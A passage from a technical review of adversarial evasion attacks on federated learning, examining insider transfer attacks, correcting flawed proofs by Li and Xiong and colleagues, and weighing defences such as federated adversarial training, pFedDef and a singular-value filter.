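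| Number of clients sharing the data | −0.63 (p = .003) | −0.83 (p < .001) |
| Dirichlet α (more even mix) | 0.59 (p = .006) | 0.07 (p = .76) |
| Classes per client, 10 clients | 0.80 (p < .001) | 0.45 (p = .009) |
| Classes per client, 100 clients | 0.76 (p < .001) | 0.67 (p = .005) |
| Inequality of dataset sizes | −0.44 (p = .05) | 0.05 (p = .84) |
| Clients averaged, surrogate with all the data | −0.79 (p < .001) | −0.83 (p < .001) |
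| Clients averaged, surrogate with 30 clients' data | −0.71 (p < .001) | −0.77 (p < .001) |

Most of the correlations agree with the claim that scattered and uneven data make transfer harder. For the CNN, however, neither the Dirichlet concentration nor unequal dataset sizes had a detectable effect. Li and colleagues acknowledge both null results in their statistics, but they also say the plots show the transfer rate rising with α for both networks, and their conclusion presents the effect of uneven data as general.

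The paper's text and table also report different p-values for the effect of the number of clients. The text gives 0.03 for ResNet50 and 0.01 for the CNN, while the table gives 0.003 and below 0.001. The direction of the effect is the same either way.

Several of these results are weak. Li and colleagues ran 14 tests and counted any p-value below 0.1 as significant, so one or two would probably pass by chance even if nothing had an effect. The ResNet50 result for unequal dataset sizes, at p = .05, is the most doubtful. The coefficients and p-values also imply that the weaker correlations rest on about 20 results each. With so few, the CNN tests could have missed a moderate effect, so they don't rule one out.

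A rank correlation also measures how consistently the transfer rate falls, not how far. A drop from 80% to 79% could produce the same coefficient as a drop from 80% to 20%.

Changing the number of clients also changes how much data each one holds and how long it trains per round. If 10 clients share the 50,000 pictures, each holds 5,000 and, with five passes in batches of 50, takes 500 training steps per round. If 100 clients share them, each holds 500 and takes 50 steps. The lower transfer rate could come from the number of clients, the smaller datasets or the shorter local training.

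Lower accuracy is another possible cause. Very uneven data usually makes a federated model less accurate, and Li and colleagues do not report how accurate each of these targets was on unaltered pictures. They explain weak surrogates by arguing that inaccuracy moves the decision boundaries of the two models apart. The same would happen with a good surrogate and an inaccurate target, so uneven data could protect the model by making it less accurate.

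Andreina and colleagues found that splitting the data among a group of seven separate models instead of three raised robustness to transferred attacks from 60% to 74% but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 87% to 81%. Uneven data made no significant difference (p = .855), but the test was mild, with α at 0.9 and no more than seven models.

Uneven data clearly made adversarially trained models less accurate under attack. Xiong and colleagues found that the accuracy of a federated VGG11 under one transferred attack fell from 81.6% with an even mix of classes to 47.5% with an uneven one. Zhang and colleagues (2023) reported a smaller fall, from 32.0% to 26.8%, averaged over four attacks. An operator therefore can't count on differences between its clients to protect the model, and has little control over those differences anyway.

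### Averaging more clients per round

The number of clients averaged in each round had the most consistent effect. Li and colleagues varied this number from 1 to 100, and the transfer rate fell as the number rose for both networks and both surrogates. The trend also appeared at different stages of training, on SVHN, and when the surrogate and target had different designs (ResNet50 and VGG16). Li and colleagues advise operators to average more clients per round and offer a mathematical argument for why this should help.

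They repeated the experiment with three other rules for combining updates and again saw falling transfer rates, but they give no coefficients for these results. Two of the rules were Krum and trimmed mean. They call the third the geometric mean in the text but the geometric median in the plot, which is a different calculation.

The result for Krum doesn't fit Li and colleagues' explanation well. Standard Krum keeps only one update, so selecting more clients gives it more candidates but nothing to average. If transfer still becomes harder, averaging can't be the whole cause. Krum may pick a more typical update when it has more candidates, or they may have used a variant that averages several updates.

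The mismatch explanation also fits these results. When the server selects one client per round, the model passes from client to client, which is fairly close to ordinary central training. Averaging many clients makes the training less like central training, and so perhaps makes the target less similar to a centrally trained surrogate. Because both surrogates in this experiment were centrally trained, the experiment can't show whether averaging makes the target more robust or only less similar to the surrogates.

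The distinction matters because the attacker can adapt. Li and colleagues did not test their advice against an attacker that trains its surrogate in a simulated federation, although such training had raised the transfer rate in their experiments. To settle whether federated training itself makes the attack harder, an experiment would have to vary the number of clients averaged, keep the optimiser settings equal, and attack every target with both central and federated surrogates.

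Until then, averaging more clients is reasonable if it adds little overhead, but it isn't a reliable defence. In a federation of phones, it means more communication in each round. It also brings any poisoners into more rounds, though with less weight in each average. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that rare selection was a main reason poisoning did so little damage. A small federation of organisations has little to gain because most of its members already take part in every round. The three mail providers, for example, can't average more than three updates.

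The correlations also come from one research group and from image classifiers in simulated federations of at most a few hundred clients. They can't show whether averaging updates from thousands of phones would continue the trend, or whether averaging would have any effect on a spam filter.

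## Mathematical arguments about transfer between clients and the shared model

A proof could cover federations of any size, not only those simulated in experiments. Li and colleagues argue mathematically that federated training makes transfer harder. Xiong and colleagues mathematically relate transfer between two clients to the difference between their data. Both arguments contain errors, but part of each is still useful after correction.

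### Why the cosine between gradients matters

Li and colleagues start from a calculation by Demontis and colleagues. Let $\ell$ be the target's loss on an input $x$ and $\hat\ell$ the surrogate's loss on the same input. For a small change $\delta$, a straight-line approximation gives the target's new loss:

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \delta^{\top}\nabla_x \ell(x)$$

The last term multiplies each component of the change by the matching component of the gradient and adds up the products. An attacker without the target's weights can't compute this gradient, so it maximises the same expression for the surrogate. Among all changes of Euclidean length at most $\varepsilon$, the best one points along the surrogate's gradient and uses the whole budget:

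$$\hat\delta = \varepsilon\, \frac{\nabla_x \hat\ell}{\|\nabla_x \hat\ell\|_2}$$

Substituting this change into the target's approximation gives the rise in the target's loss:

$$\Delta \ell = \varepsilon\, \frac{\nabla_x \hat\ell^{\top}\nabla_x \ell}{\|\nabla_x \hat\ell\|_2} = \varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x \ell\|_2\, R$$

$R$ is the gradient alignment defined earlier, the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with the target's weights would raise the loss by $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x \ell\|_2$, so $R$ is the fraction of this white-box increase that the transferred attack achieves.

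Suppose an input has two values, the budget is 0.1, the surrogate's gradient is (3, 4) and the target's is (12, 5). The surrogate's gradient has length 5, so the attacker changes the input by (0.06, 0.08). The target's loss rises by 0.06 × 12 + 0.08 × 5 = 1.12. A white-box attacker would raise it by 0.1 × 13 = 1.30, so $R$ is 0.86. If the target's gradient were (1.2, 0.5), $R$ would still be 0.86, but the loss would rise by only 0.112, which might not be enough to change the answer. The cosine is therefore useful for comparing surrogates against one target, but it isn't enough to predict whether an attack will succeed.

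The result also depends on how the budget limits the change. If each value may move by at most 0.1, the best change depends only on the signs of the gradient's components. Both gradients in the example have two positive components, so both attackers would choose (0.1, 0.1), and the transferred attack would be as effective as a direct one. Li and colleagues used this kind of limit in their experiments but a Euclidean limit in their theory.

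Demontis and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten eights and nines, training targets and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 images. The better a surrogate's gradients matched the target's, the closer the transferred attack came to the white-box one, and the correlation was statistically significant. Kim and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 show the same pattern. Their alignment measure, where lower means better aligned, was 0.00 for clients under federated averaging, 0.78 under FedEM and 1.31 under local training. Internal attacks were most effective under federated averaging, less effective under FedEM and least effective under local training. If these figures are angles in radians, the cosines are 1, 0.71 and 0.26.

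In some of their poisoning experiments, Demontis and colleagues found that an attack built on a surrogate did more damage than a white-box attack, and they cite a similar finding for evasion. The straight-line approximation can't explain this, because a cosine can't exceed 1. Their explanation is that a smoother surrogate can lead the search to a better solution than the target's own, more irregular loss would.

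The cosine is also the same in both directions, so it can't explain why examples in Li and colleagues' ResNet50 experiments transferred much better from federated to central models than from central to federated ones. The size of the target's gradients or the smoothness of the surrogate might explain the difference.

### Theorem 6.1 and its assumptions

To link the cosine to federated training, Li and colleagues assume that a model's gradient with respect to its input always points along its weight vector $\theta$. This holds for simple linear classifiers such as logistic regression, but not for deep networks, where the gradient's direction changes from input to input. Under this assumption, the cosine between two models' gradients becomes the cosine between their weight vectors, which can be analyzed using theorems about training.

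Li and colleagues then narrow the analysis to a quadratic family of models, $f(\theta) = \sum_x (x\theta)^2$. They assume that the loss has curvature of at most $L$ and is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount $\mu$ and so has a single lowest point. The strong convexity assumption does not hold for the loss of ResNet50.

With these assumptions, their Theorem 6.1 states:

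$$\mathbb{E}[R] \;\ge\; \frac{2\mu\,\|\theta_\star\|^2\,(T + \gamma - 1)}{\kappa\,\left[\,4(B+C) + \mu^2\gamma\, s\,\right]}$$

$$B = \sum_k p_k^2\sigma_k^2 + 6L\Gamma + 8(E-1)^2G^2, \qquad C = \frac{4}{K}E^2G^2$$

Here $\theta_\star$ are the weights of the best possible central model, and $R$ measures how well the federated model aligns with it. $T$ is the total number of training steps, $s$ is the expected squared distance between $\theta_\star$ and the weights after the first step, $E$ is the number of steps a client takes between averagings, and $K$ is the number of clients averaged. $G^2$ is an upper bound on the squared length of the gradients, $\sigma_k^2$ measures the random noise in client $k$'s gradients, and $p_k$ is that client's weight in the average. Finally, $\kappa = L/\mu$, and $\gamma$ is the larger of $8\kappa$ and $E$.

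$\Gamma$ measures how much the clients' data conflict. It is the lowest loss one shared model can reach, minus the average of the lowest losses the clients could reach separately. Suppose providers A and C count equally and differ only over the weight $w$ on "invoice", with losses $(w-0.4)^2$ and $(w-1)^2$. The best shared weight is 0.7, which gives each provider a loss of 0.09. Each could reach zero separately, so $\Gamma$ is 0.09.

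Li and colleagues represent central training by setting $E$ and $K$ to 1. The table gives the terms in $G^2$ for several settings.

| Setting | Local steps $E$ | Clients averaged $K$ | $8(E-1)^2$ | $4E^2/K$ | Total, times $G^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central training | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Federated | 5 | 10 | 128 | 10 | 138 |
| Federated | 5 | 1 | 128 | 100 | 228 |
| Federated | 5 | 100 | 128 | 1 | 129 |
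| Federated | 50 | 10 | 19,208 | 1,000 | 20,208 |
| Federated | 1 | 10 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With five local steps and ten clients, the total is 138$G^2$, compared with 4$G^2$ for central training. The row with 50 steps is closer to the main ResNet50 experiments. These terms are in the denominator, so a larger total lowers the bound. Li and colleagues conclude that examples made on a central model transfer less well to a federated model than to another central one. They also conclude that uneven data reduces transfer, because a larger $\Gamma$ lowers the bound too.

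Neither conclusion follows, because a lower bound is only a guaranteed minimum. Suppose the theorem guaranteed a cosine of at least 0.2 for a federated target and at least 0.6 for a central one. The true values could still be 0.9 for the federated target and 0.7 for the central one. To prove that transfer to the federated target is lower, Li and colleagues would need an upper bound for that target below the lower bound for the central one.

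Even if a smaller bound did mean less transfer, the table would also conflict with the experiments. Averaging 100 clients instead of one lowers the total from 228 to 129, which raises the bound and so implies more transfer, but the experiments found less. By the same reasoning, a federation that averages ten clients after every step would be easier to attack than a central model, because its total is 0.4, below that of central training.

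### Where the proof breaks down

The printed bound grows linearly with the number of training steps $T$, although no cosine can exceed 1. For example, suppose that $L = \mu = 2$, $G^2 = 1$, $\theta_\star$ has length 1, $s = 0.25$, and there is no gradient noise or conflict between clients. With five local steps and ten clients, the bound is then $(T+7)/140$, which is 0.76 after 100 steps and 7.2 after 1,000. For central training it is $(T+7)/6$, which is above 1 from the first step.

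The error is in the appendix. The proof first rewrites the federated model's excess loss, which is its loss minus the lowest possible loss, as a squared distance between the two sets of weights. It then claims that this distance is at least as large as the product of their lengths:

$$(\theta' - \theta_\star)^{\top}X^{\top}X(\theta' - \theta_\star) \;\ge\; \|\theta'\|_2\,\|\theta_\star\|_2$$

The federated model's weights are $\theta'$ and the training data is $X$. If the two models are identical, the left side is zero and the right side is positive, so the inequality is false. For example, if $X^{\top}X$ is the identity matrix, $\theta_\star = (1, 0)$ and $\theta' = (1.1, 0)$, the left side is 0.01 and the right side is 1.1. The proof would then conclude that the cosine is at least 1/0.01 = 100, when it is exactly 1. The inequality fails most badly when training succeeds and the excess loss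 approaches zero, so the bound grows without limit.

The rewriting as a distance is also wrong in general. For the quadratic loss as printed, it holds if $\theta_\star$ is zero, where that loss has its minimum, but the cosine is then undefined because a zero vector has no direction.

The last step of the proof, which replaces the excess loss with a known upper bound, is sound. Li, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved that bound in *On the Convergence of FedAvg on Non-IID Data* to show that federated averaging reaches the best shared model if the learning rate shrinks over time. Their theorem concerns how fast training converges and does not involve adversarial examples.

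A valid bound is available from the same assumptions. If the excess loss is $g$, strong convexity places the federated weights within a distance of $\sqrt{2g/\mu}$ of $\theta_\star$. As long as this distance is less than the length of $\theta_\star$, geometry limits the angle between the two vectors:

$$R \;\ge\; \sqrt{1 - \frac{2g}{\mu\,\|\theta_\star\|^2}}$$

With $\mu = 2$ and a $\theta_\star$ of length 1, an excess loss of 0.19 guarantees a cosine of at least 0.90, and one of 0.01 guarantees 0.995. This bound never exceeds 1, but it undermines the original conclusion because the excess loss goes to zero under both federated and central training. Federated training may need more steps, but in this simplified setting it ends at the same weights as central training and so gives no lasting protection.

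A lasting difference between federated and central training is possible if the learning rate stays fixed. Li, Yang and colleagues constructed a regression problem in which federated averaging with a fixed learning rate and $E > 1$ local steps settles away from the best model, at a distance at least proportional to the learning rate times $E - 1$. This could make a federated target differ from a central surrogate, which would fit the mismatch explanation of the experiments. But the difference depends on how the operator trains, and an attacker could reproduce much of it by simulating a federation.

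### Averaged predictions and averaged weights

Theorem 6.5 is meant to explain why averaging more clients in each round made attacks less successful. It applies a standard result, the split of squared error into bias and variance, to adversarial examples $x'$:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|y - f_n(x')\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|y - \bar f(x')\|^2 + \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar f(x') - f(x')\|^2$$

Here $f_n$ is the average of $n$ models trained independently on different samples of data, and $\bar f$ is the average over all possible samples. The first term on the right is the squared bias, the error that such models share. The second is the variance, which comes from differences between the models and shrinks as $n$ grows.

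Suppose the correct output is 1 and an altered input lowers the models' mean output to 0.2, with a variance of 0.04 across models. One model has an expected squared error of 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Averaging ten models reduces this to 0.644, and adding more models cannot bring it below 0.64, because averaging cancels only the errors that models do not share. Adversarial examples that transfer well exploit shared errors, so the theorem's guarantee is weakest for these attacks, which are the most important to defend against.

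The theorem also applies to averaging the models' predictions, whereas federated averaging averages their weights. *BUMP* (2026), a study of combining models, calls the first operation ensembling and the second merging, and groups federated learning with merging. The two can give very different results. If a model's output is the square of its only weight, models with weights 1 and −1 both output 1, but a model with their average weight outputs 0.

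When two models' weights are close together, averaging the weights gives nearly the same output as averaging the outputs. For example, if a model's output is the square of its single weight, weights of 1.0 and 1.1 give an average output of 1.105, while the average weight gives an output of 1.1025. *Balanced Direction from Multifarious Choices* (2025) notes that averaging weights approximates averaging outputs when the models come from similar training runs. Clients in a federation start each round from the same weights, so the approximation may be reasonable after a few local steps.

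The factor $1/n$ requires independent models, but models that start from the same weights and train only briefly are not independent. If the errors of each pair of models have a correlation of 0.9, averaging ten models lowers the variance in the example from 0.04 to 0.0364 instead of 0.004. Training the clients separately for longer makes them less correlated, but it also makes averaged weights a worse approximation of averaged predictions, so federated averaging can't satisfy both of the theorem's conditions well.

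Theorem 6.5 also keeps the adversarial examples fixed while $n$ changes. An insider could train its surrogate with the same amount of averaging and use it to build new examples. The theorem makes it plausible that averaging removes some accidental errors, but it doesn't prove that a federated model resists such an attacker.

### From class differences to a difference in loss

Xiong and colleagues study two clients under FedProx, an attacker $A$ and a victim $V$, each with its own version of the model. They define transferability as the difference between the two models' losses on the adversarial example:

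$$\left|\,\ell(w_A; x') - \ell(w_V; x')\,\right|$$

The name is confusing because a smaller value means more transfer. If the example causes a high loss on the attacker's model and the difference between the two models' losses is small, it must also cause a high loss on the victim's model.

The derivation starts from the assumption that the loss changes by at most $\iota$ per unit of distance between two sets of weights. The loss difference is then at most $\iota\,\|w_A - w_V\|$, and the remaining step is to bound the distance between the weights.

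Both clients start the round from the weights that the server sent, so the distance is initially zero. Let $d_j$ be the distance after $j$ local steps. Each step can enlarge the existing distance by a factor $b$ and add a new amount because the clients have different mixes of classes:

$$d_{j} \le b\, d_{j-1} + \eta\, D\, G_{\max}, \qquad b = 1 - \eta\mu + \eta\lambda, \qquad D = \sum_c \left|\,p_V(c) - p_A(c)\,\right|$$

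$\eta$ is the learning rate, $\mu$ is now the strength of the FedProx penalty, and $\lambda$ limits how quickly gradients change as the weights change. $G_{\max}$ is the largest gradient for any class, treated here as constant. $p_A(c)$ and $p_V(c)$ are the shares of each client's data that belong to class $c$. Applying the inequality $m$ times and multiplying by $\iota$ gives the bound:

$$\left|\,\ell(w_A; x') - \ell(w_V; x')\,\right| \;\le\; \iota\,\eta\, D\, G_{\max} \sum_{j=0}^{m-1} b^{\,j}$$

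Suppose 70% of provider C's mail is spam and 40% of provider A's is. The difference is 0.3 for spam and 0.3 for honest mail, so $D$ is 0.6. With $\eta = 0.01$, $\mu = 1$, $\lambda = 11$, $G_{\max} = 2$ and $\iota = 5$, $b$ is 1.1. The distance between the two filters is at most 0.012 after one step, 0.0252 after two and 0.0397 after three. After three steps, the two filters' losses on the same message differ by at most 5 × 0.0397, or about 0.20. If C finds a message with a loss of 4.0 on its own filter, the loss on A's filter is at least 3.8. With the usual cross-entropy loss, A's filter would give the correct label a probability of at most about 2%.

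The formula in Xiong and colleagues' theorem differs from this in two ways. It has a plus sign between the class differences and the sum over steps, although their derivation gives a product. It also adds the class differences before taking the absolute value, which always gives zero because each client's shares add up to 1. In the mail example, the differences are 0.3 and −0.3.

| Version of the formula, mail example | Largest possible loss difference |
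|---|---|
| Product, absolute differences | 0.20 |
| Product, signed differences | 0 |
| Plus sign, absolute differences | 6.65 |
| Plus sign, signed differences (as printed) | 6.62 |

The second row would mean that any two clients' models have identical losses, whatever their data. With the printed plus sign, the class mix has almost no influence, which contradicts the conclusion that Xiong and colleagues draw from the theorem. *Federated Learning with Non-IID Data* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2018) uses the same kind of argument to bound the distance between a federated model and a central one. Its earlier result has the correct form, with a product and absolute differences for each class.

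Zhao and colleagues also tested the link between class differences and weights. They divided CIFAR-10 among ten clients and varied $D$, measured between each client's data and the whole dataset, from 0 to its maximum of 1.8, where each client has a single class. As $D$ rose, the distance between the federated and central weights after one round increased, and the federated model's final accuracy fell from 81% to 44%. A large class difference can therefore make a federated model both less similar to a centrally trained one and less accurate.

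Even the corrected bound quickly becomes too loose to be useful as the number of local steps grows. In the mail example, it rises from 0.20 with three local steps to about 70 with 50. A stronger FedProx penalty tightens the bound by lowering $b$, but $b$ falls below 1 only if the penalty is greater than $\lambda$.

The derivation also assumes that clients differ only in their mix of classes, so examples within a class follow the same distribution at every client. If half of the mail at both A and C is spam, $D$ is zero and the bound implies identical models. But A's spam may consist of fake parcel notices and C's of fake job offers, and their filters would then differ.

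The bound also depends on the common starting point. If C left the federation and its old filter is 0.1 away from the current shared weights, that distance grows to 0.133 over three steps and adds about 0.67 to the bound. An insider with only data trains its surrogate from different starting weights, so the bound gives it no useful guarantee.

### The empirical check

In their simulations, Xiong and colleagues measured class differences by the sum of absolute values, as the corrected formula requires. The rank correlations between this measure and the gap in loss, above 0.4 on one dataset and above 0.5 on the other, are therefore relevant to the corrected bound. The attack's success also fell sharply as the weights moved apart, which supports the first step of the derivation more directly.

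These correlations of 0.4 to 0.5 support the direction of the effect but explain only about 16% to 25% of the variation in the ranks. A larger gap in loss also does not necessarily protect the victim's model. If an altered picture has a loss of 9 on the attacker's model and 5 on the victim's, the gap is 4, but both models are very likely wrong. This may be why uneven data gave the undefended models in the same study no visible protection.

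### What a proof of protection would need

After correction, both theories support the claim that an attacker does well with a model whose weights are close to the target's. Nearby weights give nearly parallel gradients in the linear setting of Li and colleagues, and nearly equal losses in the setting of Xiong and colleagues. Both results suggest that an insider with a recent copy of the model has an advantage. Neither shows that an attacker with a more distant model will fail, so neither justifies relying on varied data or averaging for protection.

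For deep networks, the distance between weights is also a poor measure of how differently two models behave. Reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, can change the weights substantially without changing any prediction. Two networks trained from different starting points can therefore have very different weights and still make the same mistakes.

*TRS* (2021), a study of transfer between models in general, proves lower and upper bounds on the probability that an adversarial example fools two models. The upper bound requires the models to be smooth, meaning that their gradients change slowly as the input changes, in addition to having gradients at right angles to each other. Without smoothness, two decision boundaries can lie very close together even when the models' gradients are at right angles almost everywhere, and a small change to the input can then cross both.

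Even this guarantee covers only small budgets. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025), which extends the bound to models that differ in smoothness and gradient size, restates the condition for the original version:

$$\ell_{\min} - \varepsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1+\bar S}{2}}\right) - \beta\varepsilon^2 > 0$$

In this formula, $B$ is the largest gradient length, $\beta$ limits how quickly gradients change, $\bar S$ is the largest cosine between the two models' gradients at any input, and $\ell_{\min}$ is a minimum loss that depends on the models and the unaltered data. With invented values of $\ell_{\min} = 1$, $B = 10$, $\beta = 100$ and $\bar S = 0$, the guarantee covers Euclidean budgets up to about 0.046, far below the 1.74 that a limit of 8/255 per value allows on a CIFAR-10 image. To prove protection at the larger budget, an operator would need far smoother models with much smaller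 gradients that also differ from the attacker's.

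## Trials of defences against the insider

An operator that can't detect an insider during training can still try to make the finished model harder to fool, or make one client's copy less useful for attacking the others. Most of the defences that researchers have tested against evasion build on adversarial training. Robust aggregation achieves neither aim because it only filters updates. There is only weak evidence that averaging over more clients helps.

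### Federated adversarial training

Adversarial training puts the attacker's problem inside the ordinary training problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Adversarial training searches for the most harmful change to each input, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed inputs. In the federated version described in *SAFE* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, each client builds adversarial examples from its own data, trains on them, and sends its weights to the server to be averaged. Other versions add to this method, such as the one in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025), where clients also train on inputs with random noise and use "soft" labels that leave some probability for the other classes.

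In the mail federation, provider B would take a spam message, find the five word changes that most lower its spam score, and train the filter to block the altered message too. A and C would do the same with their own mail. C therefore helps to harden the filter and, if the federation shares its model, gets a copy of the hardened version, which an outsider does not have. C can then use the final weights to search again for any weaknesses left after training.

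Kim and colleagues tested adversarial training against both outsiders and insiders. Each client altered half of its training data with ten-step PGD, using the same perturbation budget as the later attack. On CIFAR-10, the hardened shared model correctly classified 80% of unaltered pictures, 77% under an outsider's attack and 30% under an insider's. Without the defence, the figures were 93%, 2% and 0%. Hardening lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 13 points and stopped the outsider almost completely, but the insider still succeeded on most pictures.

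This comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of being a member. As Kim and colleagues describe it, the insider attacked from an adversarially trained model, while the outsider's surrogate model came from ordinary federated averaging. The 47-point gap therefore combines the effect of membership with the effect of having a surrogate similar to the target. In the undefended federation, where the outsider's surrogate did match the target, the outsider did almost as much damage as the insider. An outsider that knew about the defence could also adversarially train its surrogate, so the 77% applies to an attacker that ignores the defence.

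The 30% may also be too high, because the attack took only ten steps. Each step moved every value by 0.01, which for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture is a Euclidean length of about 0.55. An attack that always moves in the same direction needs nine steps to reach the budget of 4.5, so a ten-step attack can barely change direction. When Kim and colleagues gave the insider more steps, accuracy fell further, though less for the hardened models than for the others.

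### pFedDef: hardening combined with personalisation

pFedDef, the defence that Kim and colleagues propose, applies adversarial training to FedEM, the personalised method in which clients share several component networks and combine them in their own proportions. It works as follows:

1. The operator sets a target $G$, the share of all training data that should be adversarial. Each client $c$ reports the largest share $R_c$ that its hardware can produce.
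2. The algorithm sets each client's actual share $F_c$. Clients with spare capacity take on more than $G$ to make up for clients that can't reach it.
3. Every few rounds, each client uses its own current personalised model to build a new set of adversarial examples.
4. The clients run FedEM on the mixture of ordinary and adversarial data.

In the second step, the algorithm tries to give every component its fair share of adversarial examples. The printed formula leaves one client index undefined, but its evident meaning is:

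$$\min_{F}\; \sum_{m} \left|\, \sum_{c} (F_c - G)\, |D_c|\, \pi_{c,m} \right| \quad \text{subject to} \quad F_c \le R_c$$

Here $|D_c|$ is the number of examples client $c$ holds and $\pi_{c,m}$ is the share of them that belongs to component $m$.

Suppose, leaving C aside, that A has 60,000 messages, 80% of them business mail and 20% private, while B has 30,000 in the opposite proportions. The target is to convert half of all messages into adversarial ones, which means 27,000 business messages and 18,000 private ones. B's computers are too slow to produce any. If A converts half of its mail, it supplies 24,000 business messages and 6,000 private ones. If it converts 56%, it reaches the business target but supplies only 6,750 private messages. The algorithm stops there because A would add four surplus business messages for every further private one. A strong client can therefore protect a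 weak one only to the extent that their data are similar.

Kim and colleagues tested this sharing while varying how many clients could produce adversarial examples. Sharing raised accuracy under attack most when few clients could produce them, and accuracy without an attack stayed about the same.

The table compares pFedDef with ordinary federated adversarial training. All figures are percentages of inputs classified correctly.

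| Dataset | Shared model: unaltered | Insider | Outsider | pFedDef: unaltered | Insider | Outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80 | 30 | 77 | 66 | 48 | 62 |
| CelebA | 78 | 18 | 69 | 78 | 35 | 61 |
| Fake News | 61 | 0 | 61 | 79 | 52 | 53 |
| CIFAR-100 | 37 | 7 | 31 | 35 | 16 | 29 |

The abstract's claim that pFedDef increases robustness to insiders by 60% comes from the CIFAR-10 row, where robustness rises from 30% to 48%, a gain of 18 percentage points. The insider still fools the model about half the time. The relative gain is larger on the other datasets, partly because the starting points are so low. On Fake News, adversarial training of a shared model gave no protection against the insider. That model was already weak, since guessing between the two classes would get about half the articles right.

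On CIFAR-10, pFedDef also lowered ordinary accuracy from 80% to 66%. If a share $q$ of all inputs came from an insider, the shared model would classify $0.80 - 0.50q$ of them correctly and pFedDef $0.66 - 0.18q$, so pFedDef is more accurate only when $q$ exceeds 44%. This comparison counts every error equally, but an operator may well care more about one deliberate fraud than about many accidental mistakes. For a spam filter, though, 14 more errors in every 100 ordinary messages would be hard to accept. On CelebA, pFedDef improved robustness without lowering ordinary accuracy, so an operator would have to measure the trade-off on its own data.

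On all four datasets, combining personalisation with adversarial training raised accuracy under an insider's attack by more than the sum of their separate gains.

Kim and colleagues attribute the gain to adversarial training pushing the clients' models further apart. The average distance between the models' decision boundaries in the adversarial direction rose from 4.5 under FedEM to 32.7 under pFedDef, but their measure of gradient alignment hardly changed (0.78 and 0.85, where higher values mean less alignment). Both results could instead arise because adversarial training moves boundaries away from the inputs, which alone widens the gap between them. If two boundaries lie at distances of 10 and 14 from an input and both distances triple, the gap grows from 4 to 12, even though the models are otherwise no less alike.

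pFedDef also held up against the averaged attacks by up to three malicious clients that had weakened plain FedEM. Kim and colleagues conclude that it would resist attacks built with other combinations of the components too, but they did not test a single insider that searches across all three hardened components at once.

A much simpler method, which Kim and colleagues call local tuning, raised accuracy under an insider's attack to roughly the level of pFedDef. After federated adversarial training, each client trains its copy of the model a little longer on its own data, so the copies become less alike. Too much tuning makes the models overfit, which lowers ordinary accuracy. Local tuning needs one network per client instead of pFedDef's three, so it seems the more sensible method for a small federation to try first.

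Personalisation may also make poisoning easier. Kim and colleagues warn that robust aggregation rules may not work with several components, which could leave pFedDef exposed to clients that send very large updates. Adversarial training did reduce the damage when 10 of the 40 clients scrambled their labels, but an operator that uses pFedDef against insiders could still weaken its protection against poisoning.

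### A filter on singular values

Xiong and colleagues add a filter in front of each client's model. Any greyscale picture is a grid of numbers, and singular value decomposition writes the grid as a sum of simple layers. Each layer is a pattern of rows multiplied by a pattern of columns, and its singular value $\sigma_i$ gives its strength. The filter multiplies each strength by a learned number $m_i$ and puts the picture back together:

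$$x = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \tilde{x} = \sum_i m_i\, \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

If a picture's layers have strengths 12, 4 and 0.5 and the filter has learned the multipliers 1, 0.9 and 0.2, the new strengths are 12, 3.6 and 0.1. The picture looks much the same, but any part of an attacker's change in the weakest layer shrinks to a fifth of its size. The clients learn the multipliers together with the weights, giving equal importance to ordinary and adversarial examples.

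The table shows accuracy under one of the four transferred attacks, an iterative gradient method with momentum, at a budget of 8/255.

| Dataset, network and mix of classes | Adversarial training | With the filter | Change in accuracy on unaltered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG11, even | 81.57% | 83.26% | −0.91 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11, uneven | 47.52% | 52.58% | −2.58 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, uneven | 47.47% | 56.73% | +2.99 |
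| SVHN, VGG11, even | 43.13% | 48.71% | −0.02 |
| SVHN, WideResNet, uneven | 23.47% | 25.20% | +1.25 |

The filter raised accuracy by 1 to 9 points under all four attacks in every setting, usually with little downside. The smallest gains could be due to chance, since the tables give no spread across repeated runs. Most of the protection comes from adversarial training, without which accuracy was below 1%.

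How these figures apply to an insider depends on which model the attacker used, which Xiong and colleagues describe only as its "local surrogate model". In a federation that trains with the defence, an insider's local model is also hardened, and under FedProx it is nearly the same as the victim's. An attack from that model should be almost as strong as a white-box attack. But the adversarially trained federated ResNet50 of Li and colleagues kept only 39% accuracy under a ten-step white-box attack with the same budget, while Xiong and colleagues report 82% after 100 steps. It is hard to believe that a small network such as VGG11 resists a nearly white-box attack twice as well. Their centrally trained comparison model lost about one point under the same attack, which adds to the doubt.

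The attacker's surrogate was therefore probably not hardened. If so, the attacker was much like the outsider that Kim and colleagues studied, whose attack also left about 80% of pictures correctly classified. The results would then be weak evidence of how well the defence works against a client that attacks from its own copy of the defended model. The defended clients also built their training examples with a "local surrogate model". If this was the same kind of model as the attacker's, the test used the kind of example that the clients had already trained on.

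The theoretical argument for the filter also supports the opposite conclusion. Xiong and colleagues argue that the filter lowers the largest gradient in their bound on the difference in loss between attacker and victim, which tightens the bound. But attacks transfer better when that difference is smaller, so a tighter bound would guarantee the attacker more success.

They report no attack designed to evade the filter. An insider has the filter as well as the network, and could compute gradients through both. The resulting attack would tend to put its changes into the strong layers, which the filter leaves almost untouched.

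### Hardening pretrained models

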